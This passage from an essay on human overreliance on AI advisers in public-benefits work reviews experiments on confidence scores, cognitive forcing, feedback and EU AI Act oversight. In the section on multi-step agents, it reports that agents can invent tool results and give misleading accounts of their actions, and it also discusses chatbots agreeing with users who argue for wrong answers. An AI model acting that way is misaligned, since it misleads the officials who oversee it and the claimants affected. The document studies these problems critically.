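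In their experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators had small effects on what people thought of an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether it was right. The experiment measured impressions, not whether people would have acted on the answer. The review by Raees and Papangelis also reports that showing an AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance, though it cites only one study for this.

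Confidence scores may be more useful for deciding which cases people should examine. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's pooled ratings for the rest, about 15% of the sentences. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people also saw the AI's evidence. In a benefits office, letting the AI decide the other 85% would take those decisions away from officials, and nobody would catch its confident mistakes. An agency could instead use the scores to choose which cases get a longer review.

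Statements of a system's limits are easy to add, but users can't learn which answers to doubt from general ones like GOV.UK Chat's reminders to double-check. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific statement with 418 people in Britain, who rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. One group first learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. Of the five introductions to the system, only this one reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and the set of cases people happened to see had a considerably larger effect.

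A specific statement about a benefits chatbot might be that it wrongly answers two in five questions about households with an older or disabled member. That would give a caseworker a reason to check its answers about those households. The skin-lesion study supports this only weakly, because it measured people's trust ratings rather than whether they followed the AI.

### Making people think first

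Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think before accepting advice. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right three times in four. Some had to choose before they saw its advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, these three groups followed its advice 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away.

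Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without it, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed (57% against 56%), which implies that people with forcing lost about as much by rejecting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice.

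Newer studies are less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to consider what would happen if a step changed. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those asked about changed steps, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants, people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than those who got no questions. These results poorly support the paper's conclusion that asking people to identify assumptions reduces overreliance.

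*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites another failure, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce how much AI recommendations biased decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing can even worsen automation bias in some settings.

Forcing also annoys people. Participants in the meal experiment gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and forcing helped people more if they enjoyed demanding thought. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals to tolerate forcing in high-stakes work, but expects people to abandon routine tools that use it. Caseworkers in Los Angeles used their chatbot less and less even without forcing. It is probably wise to save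 forcing for answers that could cost a client a lot of money.

### Feedback, and time to disagree

Training people about errors in judgement has had mixed results in medicine. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which such training reduced mental health professionals' diagnostic errors in written cases, and another study in which it did not help medical students. Neither study tested advice from AI.

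Feedback on an adviser's mistakes seems more promising, because people can't match their reliance to its accuracy if they never see how accurate it is. In the skin-lesion study, participants never learned the right diagnoses, and their ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. But in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, learning whether an answer was right eliminated the effect of the indicators. This evidence is indirect, since neither study compared people who got feedback on a series of answers with people who didn't.

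An agency could circulate a monthly list of the questions its chatbot got wrong, with the right answers, and tell staff immediately when they miss an error planted to test them. If an expert needs ten minutes to check an answer, auditing 200 answers would take about 33 hours, or most of one person's working week, but the whole agency could use the results.

Officials who notice a mistake also need time to investigate it and some protection if they disagree with the system. The Polish clerks who almost never overrode the computer mostly had neither. If an agency handles 400 cases a day and spends ten extra minutes on one case in five, it needs about 13 more hours of staff time a day, or nearly two full-time posts. Managers may find that hard to justify when they bought the system to save money.

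Changing incentives would be cheaper. In the maze experiments, overreliance fell when accuracy paid more, so a target that rewards only the number of cases closed may well encourage overreliance. An agency could also ask staff to justify a random sample of the decisions where they agreed with the adviser, so that disagreeing is not the only choice that brings paperwork. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and keeping up their skills. These proposals are sensible, but the paper does not test them.

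### Does a duty of human oversight help?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, remain alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the result. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

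Being aware of automation bias is little use to an official who lacks the knowledge or time to check an answer. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 assumes people can oversee AI effectively, although studies have found they often do it badly. It also notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. These points support the criticism that the oversight duty may legitimise a system nobody can really check. The agency would gain public confidence and an official to blame for mistakes, while claimants would get little or no protection.

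Oversight can even increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of these but also overturns 5% of the 900 sound ones, which adds 45 mistakes. The agency ends up with 105 wrong decisions, five more than if it had followed every recommendation.

Defenders of the duty of human oversight can reply that oversight can be tested. An agency can plant errors in the system's output to see how many its reviewers catch, and compare the reviewers' final decisions with the system's own. Regulators could ask for these results before they accept human review as a safeguard. If reviewers failed, the agency would have to make checking easier, improve the system or stop using it. Human oversight has also worked in some places. In Allegheny County, for example, screeners partly corrected for faulty risk scores.

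This reply is persuasive for benefit and tax rules, where experts can usually establish the right answer. It is weaker for decisions such as whether to investigate a family, where there might be no agreed answers to test against. An agency might also test its best staff on a quiet day and report the results as typical. Even so, a duty that requires regular tests is much better than one that an agency can meet by putting an official's name on every decision.

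### AI agents that act in many steps

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps with little human direction. It might apply for benefits on someone's behalf, for instance, by reading their payslips, calculating their income, looking up deductions, filling in the form and submitting it. If it takes ten steps, gets each right 99% of the time and makes its errors independently, it will complete only about 90% of applications without a mistake. An official who sees just the finished form may not be able to tell where the agent went wrong. Checking all ten steps at 30 seconds each would take her five minutes, which could use up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

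Mitchell and colleagues write that agents can also produce information faster than people can read it, invent the results of tools they are supposed to have used, and give misleading accounts of what they did. Agents can cause approval fatigue by asking for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. A person who is asked to approve every step may therefore not be making the decisions in practice.

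Reviewing the agent's plan at the start would be quicker, but a sound plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out correctly. The study by Ghosh and colleagues suggests that questions about a plan may not help people find its faults. In their paper on measuring overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues note that added friction and selective delegation can influence how people rely on agents in multi-step tasks. The evidence on low-effort checks suggests pausing the agent once, before it does something hard to reverse, and showing each important figure beside its source document. This is an inference from simpler tasks.

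### Matching measures to causes

An agency can choose among these measures according to what its tests reveal about why people rely on the adviser.

| Cause | Measure | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Poor calibration | Feedback on the adviser's real mistakes | Indirect evidence |
| Convenience | Links and quotations that make checking quick | Experiments, mostly with lay people |
| Habit | A compulsory first answer on costly questions | Inference, since the forcing experiments did not test established habits |
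| Dependence | Regular practice without the adviser, current manuals and staffed helplines | Inference, with a precedent in nuclear power |
| Cultivated trust | Design and purchasing targets based on accuracy instead of satisfaction | Experiments on flattery, but inference about purchasing |

The best evidence is for making a chatbot's answers easier to check, but that won't help someone like Elena, the caseworker who ignored a direct link to the manual. It could also make the chatbot so convenient that staff stop practising their work without it. An agency that adds links should therefore still test occasionally what its staff can do without the chatbot.

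To address cultivated trust, the agency has to change what it asks of its supplier. Naveed and Fain's test suggests that a model instructed to put accuracy first agrees less often with users who argue for a wrong answer. The agency's contract could require a minimum score on leading questions like these and stop paying the supplier by the conversation. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a contract changes how much people rely on the chatbot.

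Staff and citizens also need different remedies for dependence. Practising without the AI may keep a caseworker's skills fresh, but it doesn't help a taxpayer who never had those skills and needs a person to answer the phone.
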